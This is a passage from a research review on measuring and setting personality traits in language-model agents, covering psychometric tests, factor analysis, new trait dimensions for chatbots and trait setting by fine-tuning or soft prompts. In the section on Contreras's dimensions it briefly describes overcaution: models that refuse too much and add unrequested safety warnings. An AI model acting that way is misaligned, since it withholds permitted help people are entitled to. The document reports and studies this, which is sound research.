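The 1,250 sets of answers come from 50 characters, not 1,250 people. Each character answered every item 25 times, with slightly different wording each time. The statistics therefore mostly describe how a model's answers differ from character to character. Good results would show that the model can play different people coherently, which is a weaker finding than that it has a personality of its own. But for a designer who sets an agent's manner with a persona prompt, it is more useful to know whether the model can play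 a character.

To count as reliable, a trait's scores had to reach .70 on Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega. Alpha is not enough by itself because it rises with the number of items. For example, if 60 items have equal variances and an average correlation of only .10, alpha is (60 × .10) / (1 + 59 × .10) = .87. Lambda 6 reflects how well the other items predict each item, and omega reflects how far the items share a single underlying factor. Any one of these statistics can mislead, as with PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, which had omegas above .99 but alphas between −.55 and .67.

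For convergent validity, the researchers correlated each trait's scores on the two questionnaires:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a respondent's extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory, x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and the sums run over all 1,250 respondents. The researchers wanted an r of at least .60. For discriminant validity, they required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by the .40 margin, ignoring minus signs. GPT-4o's correlations averaged .90 for the same trait and .42 for different traits, so it passed with a difference of .48. A correlation of .42 between supposedly different traits is still moderate by the researchers' standards.

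### Results for 18 models

Of the 18 models, six were *base* models, which had only learned to predict text, and 12 were *instruction-tuned*, which means developers had trained them further to follow instructions. The table shows ten of them.

| Model | Training | Same trait on two tests (r) | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | instruction-tuned | .69 | .23 |
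| Flan-PaLM 62B | instruction-tuned | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 7B | base | −.01 | −.03 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | instruction-tuned | .59 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | .90 | .48 |

Instruction training made the biggest difference. All six base models failed, and Llama 2 did no better with 70 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Flan-PaLM 8B, the smallest instruction-tuned version of PaLM, easily outperformed the 62-billion-parameter base version. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. A few results were too close to the threshold to classify clearly. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, the preprint gives the margin as .39 in one place and .42 in another, which fall on opposite sides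 of the threshold.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure is relevant to the charity agents because Gu and colleagues had asked an earlier version of GPT-3.5 to keep three traits separate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were reliable, and its two extraversion scores agreed well, but a character that scored high on one trait tended to score high or low on others too.

The 11 additional scales tested criterion validity. In people, for example, conscientiousness is associated with valuing achievement, conformity and security. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with these values at .74, .73 and .59. But the model answered both sets of questionnaires, so a habit in how it answers them could have produced part of the agreement. Serapio-García and colleagues recognise this problem, which is why they then tested the models' writing.

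The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that modern language models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. A designer who wants a gloomy agent is therefore probably working against the model's default.

### Moving a trait by steps

A test with a numerical scale lets researchers ask for a particular amount of a trait and check whether they got it. Serapio-García and colleagues started from a list of 70 adjectives in Lewis Goldberg's research on trait words, and a psychometrician wrote more to fill the gaps. The final list had 104 adjectives in 52 pairs, such as timid and bold. By adding "a bit", "very" or "extremely", they turned each pair into nine levels. For one pair the levels are:

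1. extremely gloomy
2. very gloomy
3. gloomy
4. a bit gloomy
5. neither gloomy nor cheerful
6. a bit cheerful
7. cheerful
8. very cheerful
9. extremely cheerful

Each prompt for a whole trait set all of that trait's adjectives to the same level. At level 4, for a slightly introverted character, the prompt began with one of the 50 biographies, followed by the description "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on. Five traits at nine levels, with 50 biographies each, made 2,250 prompts, and the model answered the 300-item questionnaire under each one.

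The scores followed the instructions closely. With Flan-PaLM 540B, the median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at level 1 to 4.98 at level 9, nearly the full range of the scale. In 11 of the 12 models, the average rank correlation between level and score was at least .80. Rank correlation measures whether scores rise in the right order, not how much they rise, so Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of .80 for extraversion although its median moved only from 2.32 to 3.10.

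Traits that the prompt left alone mostly stayed put, though conscientiousness and neuroticism wandered somewhat.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Across all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low, GPT-4o's average gap between the two extremes was 2.5 points, down from about 3.5 when the prompt set a single trait. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap fell from about 2.5 points to 1.0. An agent that has to be pessimistic, submissive and emotional together is closer to the five-trait experiment, so single-trait results are likely to overstate how well the method would work for it.

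Telling a model that it is extremely talkative and then asking whether it is talkative is somewhat circular. The researchers reduced this circularity by relying on the IPIP-NEO, whose items describe preferences and habits, such as preferring variety to routine, more often than they repeat trait adjectives. But a model can still answer such items correctly just by understanding the prompt.

### From questionnaires to social media posts

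The writing test is the best evidence for this view. Serapio-García and colleagues gave the same 2,250 descriptions to Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o and asked for Facebook status updates about work, family, friends and other topics. They aimed to collect 1.125 million updates from each model except Flan-PaLM. They then used Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on real people's status updates, to estimate Big Five traits from the models' updates.

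Questionnaire scores and text-based estimates had an average correlation of .67, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. The trait level set in the prompt also predicted the text-based estimates, with average rank correlations from .68 for Flan-PaLM to .82 for GPT-4o. The weakest single correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM's most frequent words included "happy", "relaxing" and "hope" when the prompt set neuroticism extremely low, and "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" when it set neuroticism extremely high.

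The comparison with people is too favorable to the models. The prompts covered all nine levels evenly, including extremes that few real people reach, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise a correlation. The same adjectives also appeared in both tasks. If "extremely depressed" raises a model's neuroticism score and makes its posts gloomier, the two measures will correlate even if the score doesn't help predict the posts once we know the prompt. A better test would hold the adjectives fixed and check whether differences in score still predict differences in the text.

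A character's biography can also obscure the intended trait. One character is 32, lives with his parents and plays video games all day. With neuroticism set extremely low, Flan-PaLM wrote that he was delighted with his mother's cooking and did not want a job. He sounds calm, but many readers would notice his lack of conscientiousness first.

The posts show that a trait setting can affect free writing as well as questionnaire answers. But they involve no conversation partner, and the researchers call for tests over several turns of dialogue. Gregory Serapio-García told Gates Cambridge that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts. Zierahn (2026) goes further in *Personality Without Persons?*, rejecting human frameworks as misleading for language models.

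### PersonaLLM, an early test with human readers

Apply Magic Sauce is a program, and human readers may judge the same text differently. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaLLM*, had already shown model-written text to people. They created 320 characters with GPT-3.5 and 320 with GPT-4, ten per model for each of the 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits. The prompt listed the character's five traits, for example "introverted" and "neurotic".

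The characters took the Big Five Inventory, and their answers matched their assigned traits. For GPT-4, characters assigned the high and low ends of a trait differed by 4.2 to 6.3 standard deviations, far more than is usual in psychology. Each character was then asked to write an 800-word personal story without mentioning its traits, but 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's mentioned them anyway.

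Jiang and colleagues used LIWC to compare the stories with essays by 2,467 people. Neurotic characters used more words for anxiety and extraverted characters used more positive words, as people with those traits do. GPT-4's stories matched the human essays better than GPT-3.5's did. Of the 36 word categories linked to openness in the essays, 17 were also linked to it in GPT-4's stories and 2 in GPT-3.5's.

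Human readers had more trouble identifying the traits. Five readers judged each of 32 GPT-4 stories. Individual readers identified extraversion correctly 68% of the time and the other four traits at close to chance, though majority votes were correct 84% of the time for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness. The questionnaire gap for neuroticism had been more than five standard deviations, but readers' ratings of it correlated only .23 with the characters' scores. Accuracy fell when readers knew that an AI had written the stories.

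Judge models may now do better than those readers did. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), models wrote life stories from real people's personality profiles. An independent model then recovered the profiles from the stories almost as accurately as people reproduce their own scores when they retake a test.

### Finding attitude, authority and reasoning style on human scales

To apply any of this to the charity agents, a designer has to find the agents' three traits on human scales. The adjective list helps because it assigns every pair of adjectives to a facet, a narrower part of one of the Big Five traits.

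Attitude spans two of the five traits. *Personality testing of large language models* links neuroticism to negative emotion and extraversion to positive emotion. The adjectives are split the same way, with gloomy and cheerful under extraversion and depressed and happy under neuroticism. An optimistic agent should therefore score low on neuroticism and high on the cheerful part of extraversion. The match is loose because optimism is an expectation about the future, and these scales mostly measure mood. The hospital agent that told its donor "It was not enough" was pessimistic without being anxious or sad. Raising extraversion as a whole would also make an agent more talkative and adventurous, so a designer who cares only about attitude should change only the two relevant adjective pairs.

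Authority has a closer counterpart in assertiveness, a facet of extraversion with the pairs timid–bold and unassertive–assertive. Psychologists also describe this kind of trait with the *interpersonal circumplex*, a model that places ways of dealing with other people around a circle with two axes, one from dominant to submissive and the other from warm to cold. Because the axes are independent, an agent can be commanding and kind, or meek and cold. The dominant and submissive computers of Nass and colleagues fit this model, since the researchers tried to change dominance without changing warmth. A general extraversion score mixes dominance with warmth, because it includes both assertiveness and friendliness.

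The submissive end is harder to match to a single trait. The agent that apologised and asked for help "if it isn't too much trouble" was unassertive, but it could equally be humble, which is listed under agreeableness, or unsure, which falls under conscientiousness. A low assertiveness score would capture only part of what makes it sound submissive.

Of the three traits, reasoning style fits human personality tests worst. The nearest adjective pairs are unanalytical–analytical and emotionally closed–emotionally aware. Both belong to openness, with "analytical" and "emotionally aware" at the high end. A designer who prompts for high openness is therefore asking for both, but a designer choosing between statistics and stories wants more of one and less of the other. Two agents at opposite poles of reasoning style could easily get the same openness score.

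The thinking-feeling scale of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into types, concerns how a person prefers to make decisions. A fundraiser can decide coldly that a story about one dying hedgehog will raise the most money. Serapio-García and colleagues add that personality researchers do not accept the test, because of doubts about its reliability and validity.

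## The view that dialogue agents need trait dimensions of their own

People describe voice assistants as "laggy", "robotic" and "user-friendly", words that don't fit any dimension in human personality tests. Some researchers conclude that the human dimensions are the wrong starting point. They instead collect descriptions of machines, or records of their behavior, and identify dimensions from the data.

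Psychologists arrived at the Big Five in much the same way. But the lexical hypothesis gives no reason to expect that the differences that matter between people also matter between chatbots. Dregger and colleagues report that experts in a 2023 study considered neuroticism and openness less relevant to the design of agents, and humour and honesty highly relevant, though neither of the latter is one of the five. Zierahn has since failed to recover the five factors from models' own answers.

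### How factor analysis finds a dimension

Suppose readers rate six fundraising agents on four adjectives, from 1 (does not fit) to 5 (fits perfectly). The average ratings below are invented.

| Agent | Cheerful | Gloomy | Forceful | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The analysis starts from the correlation between each pair of adjectives. Cheerful and gloomy correlate at −.83, and forceful and timid at −.50. The other four correlations are zero. Real data are never this neat, but the zeros keep the arithmetic short.

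The next step is to explain these correlations with fewer variables than there are adjectives. The model treats each rating z (rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) as a mixture of hidden factors F and a remainder e that belongs to that adjective alone:

z = λ1F1 + λ2F2 + e

The weights λ are the *loadings*. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two adjectives is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. Loadings of .91 for cheerful and −.91 for gloomy on one factor, and zero on the other, give the required correlation of .91 × (−.91) = −.83. Loadings of .71 for forceful and −.71 for timid on the other factor give −.50. Many other pairs of numbers have the same products, so in real studies researchers need more than two adjectives per factor to determine the loadings.

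A squared loading is the share of an adjective's variation that the factor accounts for. The share here is 83% each for cheerful and gloomy and 50% each for forceful and timid, so the two factors together account for two thirds of the variation in the table.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. They calculate the *eigenvalues* of the table of correlations, which measure how much variation lies along each dimension, in units where each adjective contributes 1. The four eigenvalues here are 1.83, 1.50, 0.50 and 0.17. Under a traditional rule, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which here means two. But the eigenvalues always average 1, so even random numbers produce some above 1, and the rule tends to keep too many factors. In *parallel analysis*, a stricter method, researchers generate hundreds of random tables of the same size and keep a factor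 only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the random ones. With only six agents, random numbers would often produce eigenvalues as large as those from the invented ratings.

The last steps involve more judgement. If a researcher turns both axes by 45 degrees, one factor runs from cheerful, timid agents to gloomy, forceful ones, and the other from cheerful, forceful agents to gloomy, timid ones. These factors reproduce the correlations as well as the original ones. Researchers usually choose the *rotation* in which each adjective loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others, because it is the easiest to interpret. Some rotations let the factors correlate. The researcher then reads the adjectives that load heavily on each factor and names it, for example "attitude" or "authority".

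The dimensions that emerge depend on which adjectives and agents are in the table. The table has no adjective for using statistics or stories, so reasoning style could not have emerged as a dimension. Attitude would not have emerged either if all six agents had been equally cheerful.

### Ten dimensions for voice assistants

Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*. They gathered adjectives from three sources. In a survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for an assistant. In a laboratory, 30 people asked the assistants to do things such as play a song or tell a joke, and then described the assistants' personalities. The researchers also extracted adjectives from 30,000 online reviews, including "magical", "romantic", "temperamental"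 and "laggy".

They also added 339 adjectives that Lewis Goldberg had compiled for describing people, so the human dimensions had a fair chance to appear. After removing synonyms, slang and ambiguous words, they had 349 left. Then 744 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated the assistant they used most on every adjective, from "untypical" to "typical". The factor analysis produced ten dimensions.

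| Dimension | Some of its adjectives |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, condescending |
| Dysfunctional | lazy, moody, inoperable |
| Serviceable | informative, capable, user-friendly |
| Unstable | nervous, depressive, temperamental |
| Approachable | peaceful, gentle, humble |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, cheerful |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, willing, kind |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, diplomatic, discreet |
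| Self-Conscious | independent, assertive, creative |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, passionless |

Many of the dimensions mix social words with technical ones. "Knowledgeable" would fit a conscientious person, but here it is grouped with "user-friendly", and "moody" is grouped with "inoperable". The ten factors accounted for 49% of the variation in the ratings, which Völkel and colleagues consider comparable to human Big Five models. They could not clearly assign 86 of the 349 adjectives to any factor and present the model as a starting point.

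Each row of their table is a person, whereas each row in the invented example is a different agent, and the 744 people rated only three assistants between them. Everyone who rated Alexa had used much the same product, so most of the variation probably came from differences of opinion. An owner whose Alexa keeps mishearing might call it lazy, reckless and inoperable. Völkel and colleagues note that most of the dimensions are either desirable or undesirable, and that the undesirable ones correlate with each other (Confrontational and Unstable at .64). So the ten dimensions may describe how people judge assistants better than they describe how assistants differ.

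The ratings of attitude are also hard to interpret. If attitude were a single trait, "cheerful" and "depressive" would be at opposite ends of one factor, but they belong to separate factors, Social-Entertaining and Unstable, which have a small positive correlation of .17. Some raters probably marked almost everything as typical, since it is hard to believe that people found the more cheerful assistants more depressive. Reversed items would have helped to detect this, but the researchers had kept only the positive word from pairs such as "honest" and "dishonest" to avoid confusing people with negations.

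Assistants in 2020 could hardly hold a conversation. Völkel and colleagues expected that people might perceive agents' personalities differently once conversation became more natural and agents took on other roles.

### Dimensions for language models

In 2024, Kovačević, Holz and colleagues proposed eight dimensions based on conversations with GPT-3, including profundity and instability. A later trait model from the same year had five dimensions and included advice on how to prompt for them. Dregger and colleagues took the reduction as a sign that some of the original eight overlapped with human traits. In their view, profundity and instability resemble conscientiousness and emotional stability.

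Contreras used models' answers about themselves instead of people's descriptions and found five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. *Deference* means staying within the task, treating instructions as fixed, withholding judgement and not following up. *Boldness* combines originality, such as unexpected phrasing, with confidence, such as giving clear answers to ambiguous questions. *Guardedness* is caution and a tendency to refuse too much. *Verbosity* covers unrequested material, such as preambles, disclaimers and offers to continue.

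These dimensions describe complaints that people have about chatbots, and some would make little sense in a human test. One example is ending every remark with a safety warning, which would be unusual in a person but is merely verbose in a language model.

The outside ratings were much better for some dimensions than for others. People and judge models agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (r = .63), probably because a refusal is easy to recognise. But models' descriptions of themselves as bold were essentially uncorrelated with outside ratings of boldness. Factor analysis could not have shown this, because it only identifies which answers vary together. Models that call themselves original also tend to call themselves confident, so the two items will form a factor whether or not either claim is true.

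### Traits from records of what agents do

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, avoid self-description by starting from *trajectories*, which are records of an agent's work on one task, including its messages, written reasoning and the tools it used. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks in areas such as dialogue, research and software engineering, then drew a sample of 27,803, produced by 80 models.

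The researchers described each trajectory with 318 features, 211 of which concern actions. A language model labelled each step using a published list of agent behaviours, and they calculated how often each behaviour occurred, which ones occurred together, which followed which, and whether each came early or late. The other 107 are LIWC scores for the agent's text, with code, file paths and similar material removed.

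An agent's behaviour also depends on its task and its *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

feature value = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and subtracted the task and harness effects. A feature then had to pass three tests to count as a trait:

- **Stability.** They split each model's trajectories on a task at random into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. Halves are less reliable than the whole, so they corrected the correlation r to 2r / (1 + r), which had to reach .70. That requires an r of about .54.
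- **Consistency.** Models that scored high on one task had to score high on others too, with an average correlation of at least .30 between tasks.
- **Discriminability.** Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the variation that remained.

These tests come close to the ordinary definition of a trait, and only 79 of the 318 features passed. Most countable features of an agent's work are therefore not traits of the model by these tests. The tests are also fairly lenient, since a feature could pass even if 90% of the remaining variation was between trajectories of the same model.

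Zhao and colleagues ran separate factor analyses on the action and language features, using parallel analysis to choose the number of factors. They found two action factors (*planful* and *deliberate*) and four language factors (*talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models and GPT-5.1 the least. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were the least energetic, and Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 stood out as absolutist. Newer models were more planful, a trait that correlated with task success, but scored lower on responsible and energetic. "Responsible" refers to a pattern of wording, so the lower scores don't mean that newer models behave less responsibly.

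The six factors were almost unrelated to models' answers to Big Five questionnaires, with an average absolute correlation of .11. Even energetic language and self-reported extraversion correlated at only .07 (p = .58). That p-value implies a sample of roughly 65 models, so a strong relation is unlikely, though the true correlation could be as high as about .3.

The adjustment for harnesses removes much of what would interest someone who wants to set a trait. Harnesses usually include instructions as well as tools, and designers use instructions to make an agent optimistic or submissive. After the adjustment, Zhao and colleagues are measuring the manner a model brings to any job. This still helps a designer choose a model, since they might prefer to start from an energetic one when building a cheerful fundraising agent.

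The factor analysis also has fewer independent cases than it appears to. It has one row per model, not one per trajectory, and many of the 80 models are closely related. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have a similar manner because they share training methods, they are closer to one case than two.

### Where attitude, authority and reasoning style went

None of these models has all three of the charity agents' traits as separate dimensions. The table shows the nearest matches, including those in Dregger's 2023 seven-dimension model. That model kept three of the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and added humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability.

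| Model | Attitude | Authority | Reasoning style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Völkel and colleagues | split between Social-Entertaining and Unstable | split, mainly between Self-Conscious and Approachable | no single dimension |
| Contreras | none | boldness and deference | none |
| Zhao and colleagues | energetic, loosely | absolutist, loosely | none |
| Dregger and colleagues | part of extraversion | part of extraversion | none |

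Authority appears most often, but it is split across different groups of traits. In the ratings of voice assistants, "assertive" groups with "independent" and "proud", "humble" with "gentle", and "condescending" with "abusive". An assistant that states things flatly may therefore seem independent, or it may just seem rude. Contreras uses "deference" to mean obedience more than tone. The submissive hedgehog agent sounds meek, but it is not deferential in this sense, because it apologises and then asks for money again.

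Absolutist language is also a doubtful sign of authority, because GPT-4 used fewer words such as "always" when Gu and colleagues told it to be authoritative.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring AI personality, gives another reason to separate confidence from the rest of authority. It defines traits with plain descriptions, such as "makes more confident statements", rather than finding them through factor analysis, and measures how strongly people's choices between responses encourage each trait. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of model replies, confident statements had a strength of 0.10, where a positive number means people tended to prefer the response with more of the trait. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.01, close to no preference.

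If confidence and admitting uncertainty were two ends of one scale, their numbers should be similar in size and opposite in sign, as they are for verbose (0.26) and concise (−0.23) responses. But the number for uncertainty is small, so people seem to have rewarded confidence without much minding an admission of doubt. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the number could also be small because few pairs of responses differed in uncertainty. Still, an agent can plausibly say "I don't know how many hedgehogs will survive the winter" in a commanding voice, and an authority setting that runs from certain to uncertain couldn't represent that combination.

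Verbosity was also the most encouraged trait in PRISM, and length appears under various names in nearly all this work. Contreras found a dimension for it, as did Zhao and colleagues, and it was the most important setting for extraversion in PERSONAGE's restaurant recommendations. Length can easily distort other results, because judge models tend to prefer longer responses. If a prompt for optimism also makes an agent talk more, a judge may score its responses higher because they are longer, and the higher scores may be mistaken for an effect of optimism.

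None of the sets includes reasoning style. In the ratings of voice assistants, the adjectives that might describe a rational agent are split between Serviceable ("informative") and Artificial ("passionless"), while "affectionate" and "expressive" belong to Social-Entertaining. Perhaps the right adjectives were not in the pool. The choice between statistics and stories also may not be much of a trait. A good fundraiser uses both, depending on the donor, and a tendency that changes from one message to the next would fail Zhao and colleagues' consistency test.

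### Old traits under new names

The main objection to these dimensions is that many of them resemble known traits. Dregger and colleagues raise this objection even though they want some new dimensions themselves. They point out that Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting are all recognisably agreeableness. Splitting it into three gives researchers more to measure and makes it harder to use what earlier studies found about agreeable agents. The objection also applies to dimensions that emerge from models' own answers, because a factor found in the data without using human theory can still be a well-known trait with a new label.

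Völkel and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their pool contained Goldberg's adjectives for people and the Big Five still didn't appear. But an analysis that keeps ten factors tends to split dimensions that a five-factor analysis would keep together. Approachable correlates at .42 with Social-Inclined and at .45 with Social-Assisting, so a broader factor could cover all three, although the latter two correlate at only .22 with each other. Völkel and colleagues suggest looking for such a hierarchy.

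Extraversion is a better test, because if the objection were right, this familiar trait should have reappeared in agents, and it didn't. Assertiveness and cheerfulness both belong to extraversion in people, but in ratings of voice assistants they belong to different factors, which correlate at .42. Dregger and colleagues then looked for extraversion in three experiments with 395 people, who used either a mock-up or a live agent built on a language model. They developed an *Artificial Personality Questionnaire* to measure what people perceived. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly transferred to agents. Some machine-specific dimensions also emerged, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct dimension.

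This gives some support to the design of the charity agents. The design separates attitude and authority, which the Big Five treats as one dimension, and users of voice assistants seem to have separated them too.

In the third experiment Dregger and colleagues also used the BFI-2, a revised version of the human Big Five Inventory. Its reliability was poor, and they could not interpret its factors. Serapio-García and colleagues did get reliable scores from human questionnaires, but their respondents were language models, which have learned which human traits go together and can answer accordingly. Dregger and colleagues instead asked people who had just used a chatbot to judge from a short conversation whether statements about human habits applied to it, and for many statements the conversation offered no evidence.

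The result needs repeating with more people. The three experiments averaged about 130 participants each, which is few for a factor analysis of the BFI-2's 60 items, and a small sample can make a sound questionnaire look disorganised. The small samples don't explain the poor reliability as easily.

A direct test of the objection would have the same readers rate the same agents on both sets of scales. If serviceability and conscientiousness correlated almost as highly as their reliabilities allow, the new name would add nothing. Artificiality would probably prove distinct, because none of the Big Five resembles it. When the emotional hedgehog agent writes "I still see the little one who died on Christmas Eve", a donor who knows it is a program may find the message both moving and fake. A human personality test could record that the donor was moved, but it has no item for whether the message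 seemed fake.

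## The view that a trait is best set inside the model

A designer who wants a pessimistic agent can ask for one in the prompt, which is how all the charity agents got their traits. Some researchers think the prompt is the wrong place to set a trait. A prompt is only an instruction, and the rest of the conversation also influences the agent, while training or steering changes the model that produces the text. If the change works, the agent should be pessimistic without being told to be.

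Setting a trait inside the model differs less from prompting than it may seem, because a prompt also alters the model's internal activity. Researchers usually find the directions for steering by comparing that activity under two opposite prompts. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that the same internal directions correspond to a trait whether a prompt or training produced it, according to a summary by Marks and colleagues. The disagreement is therefore mostly a practical one about which method sets a trait most exactly, keeps it in place and does the least damage to the model's other behaviour.

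### Two ways of training on examples

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers show a model example replies and adjust its parameters to make those replies more probable. The quantity they reduce, the loss, is

L = −Σ log π(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the donor's message, yₖ is the k-th token of the example reply, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. Suppose an example reply for a pessimistic agent begins "It was not enough". If the model assigns "not" a probability of .10 after "It was", the token adds 2.30 to the loss. After training raises the probability to .50, the token adds .69.

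*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. For the pessimistic agent, the preferred reply could be "It was not enough" and the rejected one "Yes, it did". The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

π₀ is the model before this training, so Δ measures how much more probable the training has made a reply. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. At the start both Δs are zero and the loss is .69. Suppose that β is .1 and that training makes the preferred reply about 7 times as probable (Δ = 2) and the rejected one about 20 times less probable (Δ = −3). The loss is then −log σ(.1 × 5) = .47.

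DPO suits personality traits because every trait has an opposite, and replies that show the opposite can serve as the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on gloomy examples makes gloomy replies more likely, while DPO also pushes the model away from cheerful ones. With either method, developers often train only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original parameters unchanged.

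### A hundred thousand replies with Big Five labels

Personality prompts often contain sentences such as "You are the life of the party". In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that language models do not attend parties, and that such sentences tend to come from the same questionnaires that researchers later use as tests. They wanted instead to use training examples that reflect how people with different personalities write.

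They started from 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its author's Big Five scores, and fine-tuned five "expert" models to write posts at the high or low end of one trait. They then took 10,000 social scenarios from a collection of dialogues by GPT-3.5 and had an ordinary model write new replies with an expert's help. At each step both models score every possible next token, and the program adds the scores:

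combined score = base score + γ × expert score

A larger γ gives the expert more influence. The method produced 100,000 one-turn exchanges in matched pairs. In one pair, the speaker with high openness suggests buying snacks to make things more fun, and the speaker with low openness asks to stick to the plan. Models wrote every line of the dialogue, so it is grounded only indirectly in the posts that people wrote.

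A classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80.4% of the experts' posts and 59.2% of the posts GPT-4o-mini wrote from a prompt. The comparison gives the experts an advantage, because they and the classifier were trained on the same Facebook data.

Li and colleagues then trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and gave them two Big Five questionnaires. They conclude that training outperforms prompting, but the gains are small. On the Big Five Inventory, the larger model's average gap between characters high and low in a trait was 3.4 points with a prompt, 3.7 with supervised fine-tuning and 3.6 with DPO. The largest possible gap is 4, so prompting left little room for improvement. On the IPIP-NEO, the smaller model's gap was 2.4 points with all three methods. Training also made the correlations between traits more like those in people, especially with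 supervised fine-tuning, which is a better argument for it.

The trained models still received a prompt naming the trait and its level. The experiment therefore compares a prompt alone with a prompt plus training, and doesn't test whether training could replace the prompt.

Li and colleagues also tested reasoning, with questions on mathematics, common sense, social situations and general knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model averaged 60.9 with high conscientiousness and 56.9 with low, and 60.4 with high agreeableness and 57.2 with low. It scored higher with low neuroticism than with high (61.2 versus 58.7), and higher with low extraversion than with high (61.1 versus 60.0). The directions of these effects broadly match what psychologists have found in people.

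The link with extraversion is doubtful. When Li and colleagues set the trait by prompt, the introverted model scored 33.4 in mathematics and the extraverted one 56.6, the opposite of what the human pattern predicts. The link with neuroticism is more consistent, since the highly neurotic model did much worse in mathematics than the calm one under both prompting (29.1 against 61.8) and DPO (22.1 against 62.5).

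All ten fine-tuned versions beat the untouched model's average of 54.5, so the improvement can't be due to any particular trait. Much of it came from common-sense questions, where scores rose from 53.7 to between 73 and 80. But after DPO, most versions scored below the untouched model. The training method therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of trait.

### Setting a trait to a number

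BIG5-CHAT offers only high and low settings for each trait, while *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) lets the designer set each Big Five trait anywhere from 0 to 100. A small neural network turns the five values into a *soft prompt*, a series of 64 artificial tokens placed before the conversation. Unlike ordinary tokens, soft tokens can take any numerical value, so they can represent an extraversion of 60 slightly differently from one of 65.

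The network learns from two kinds of material while the language model's own parameters stay fixed. The first is about 46,000 replies, roughly 30,000 of them from BIG5-CHAT and the rest from Reddit users with known Big Five scores. The second is questionnaire items, with answers that Cho and colleagues calculated from the target:

answer = 1 + 4 × target / 100, rounded to a whole number

An extraversion of 75 gives an answer of 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to the reversed item "is quiet".

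The soft prompt made the traits clearer but the dialogue less natural, so Cho and colleagues added a round of DPO. For each of 200 random personality profiles, the model wrote five candidate replies. A judge model rated how natural each reply sounded and estimated the personality it expressed. Cho and colleagues subtracted the error in expressed personality from the naturalness rating, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates as the preferred and rejected replies.

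In the main test, two agents with different random profiles talked for ten turns about a topic that should bring out one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Judges then said which agent had more of the trait, so guessing would be right half the time. Three judge models rated 100 dialogues for each combination of method and model (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B), and 59 people made 984 evaluations of dialogues from Llama. The table gives the results for three of the five methods, with naturalness on a scale from 0 to 100.

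| Method | Trait correct, people | Naturalness, people | Trait correct, judge models | Naturalness, judge models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 73.3% | 74.4 | 51.3–65.3% | 39.4–54.1 |
| Steering | 78.5% | 20.2 | 74.3–80.3% | 2.6–21.6 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 72.7–76.3% | 39.1–45.4 |

Steering made the traits easy to recognise and ruined the conversation. FATE-5 kept most of the naturalness, though people still found prompting more natural.

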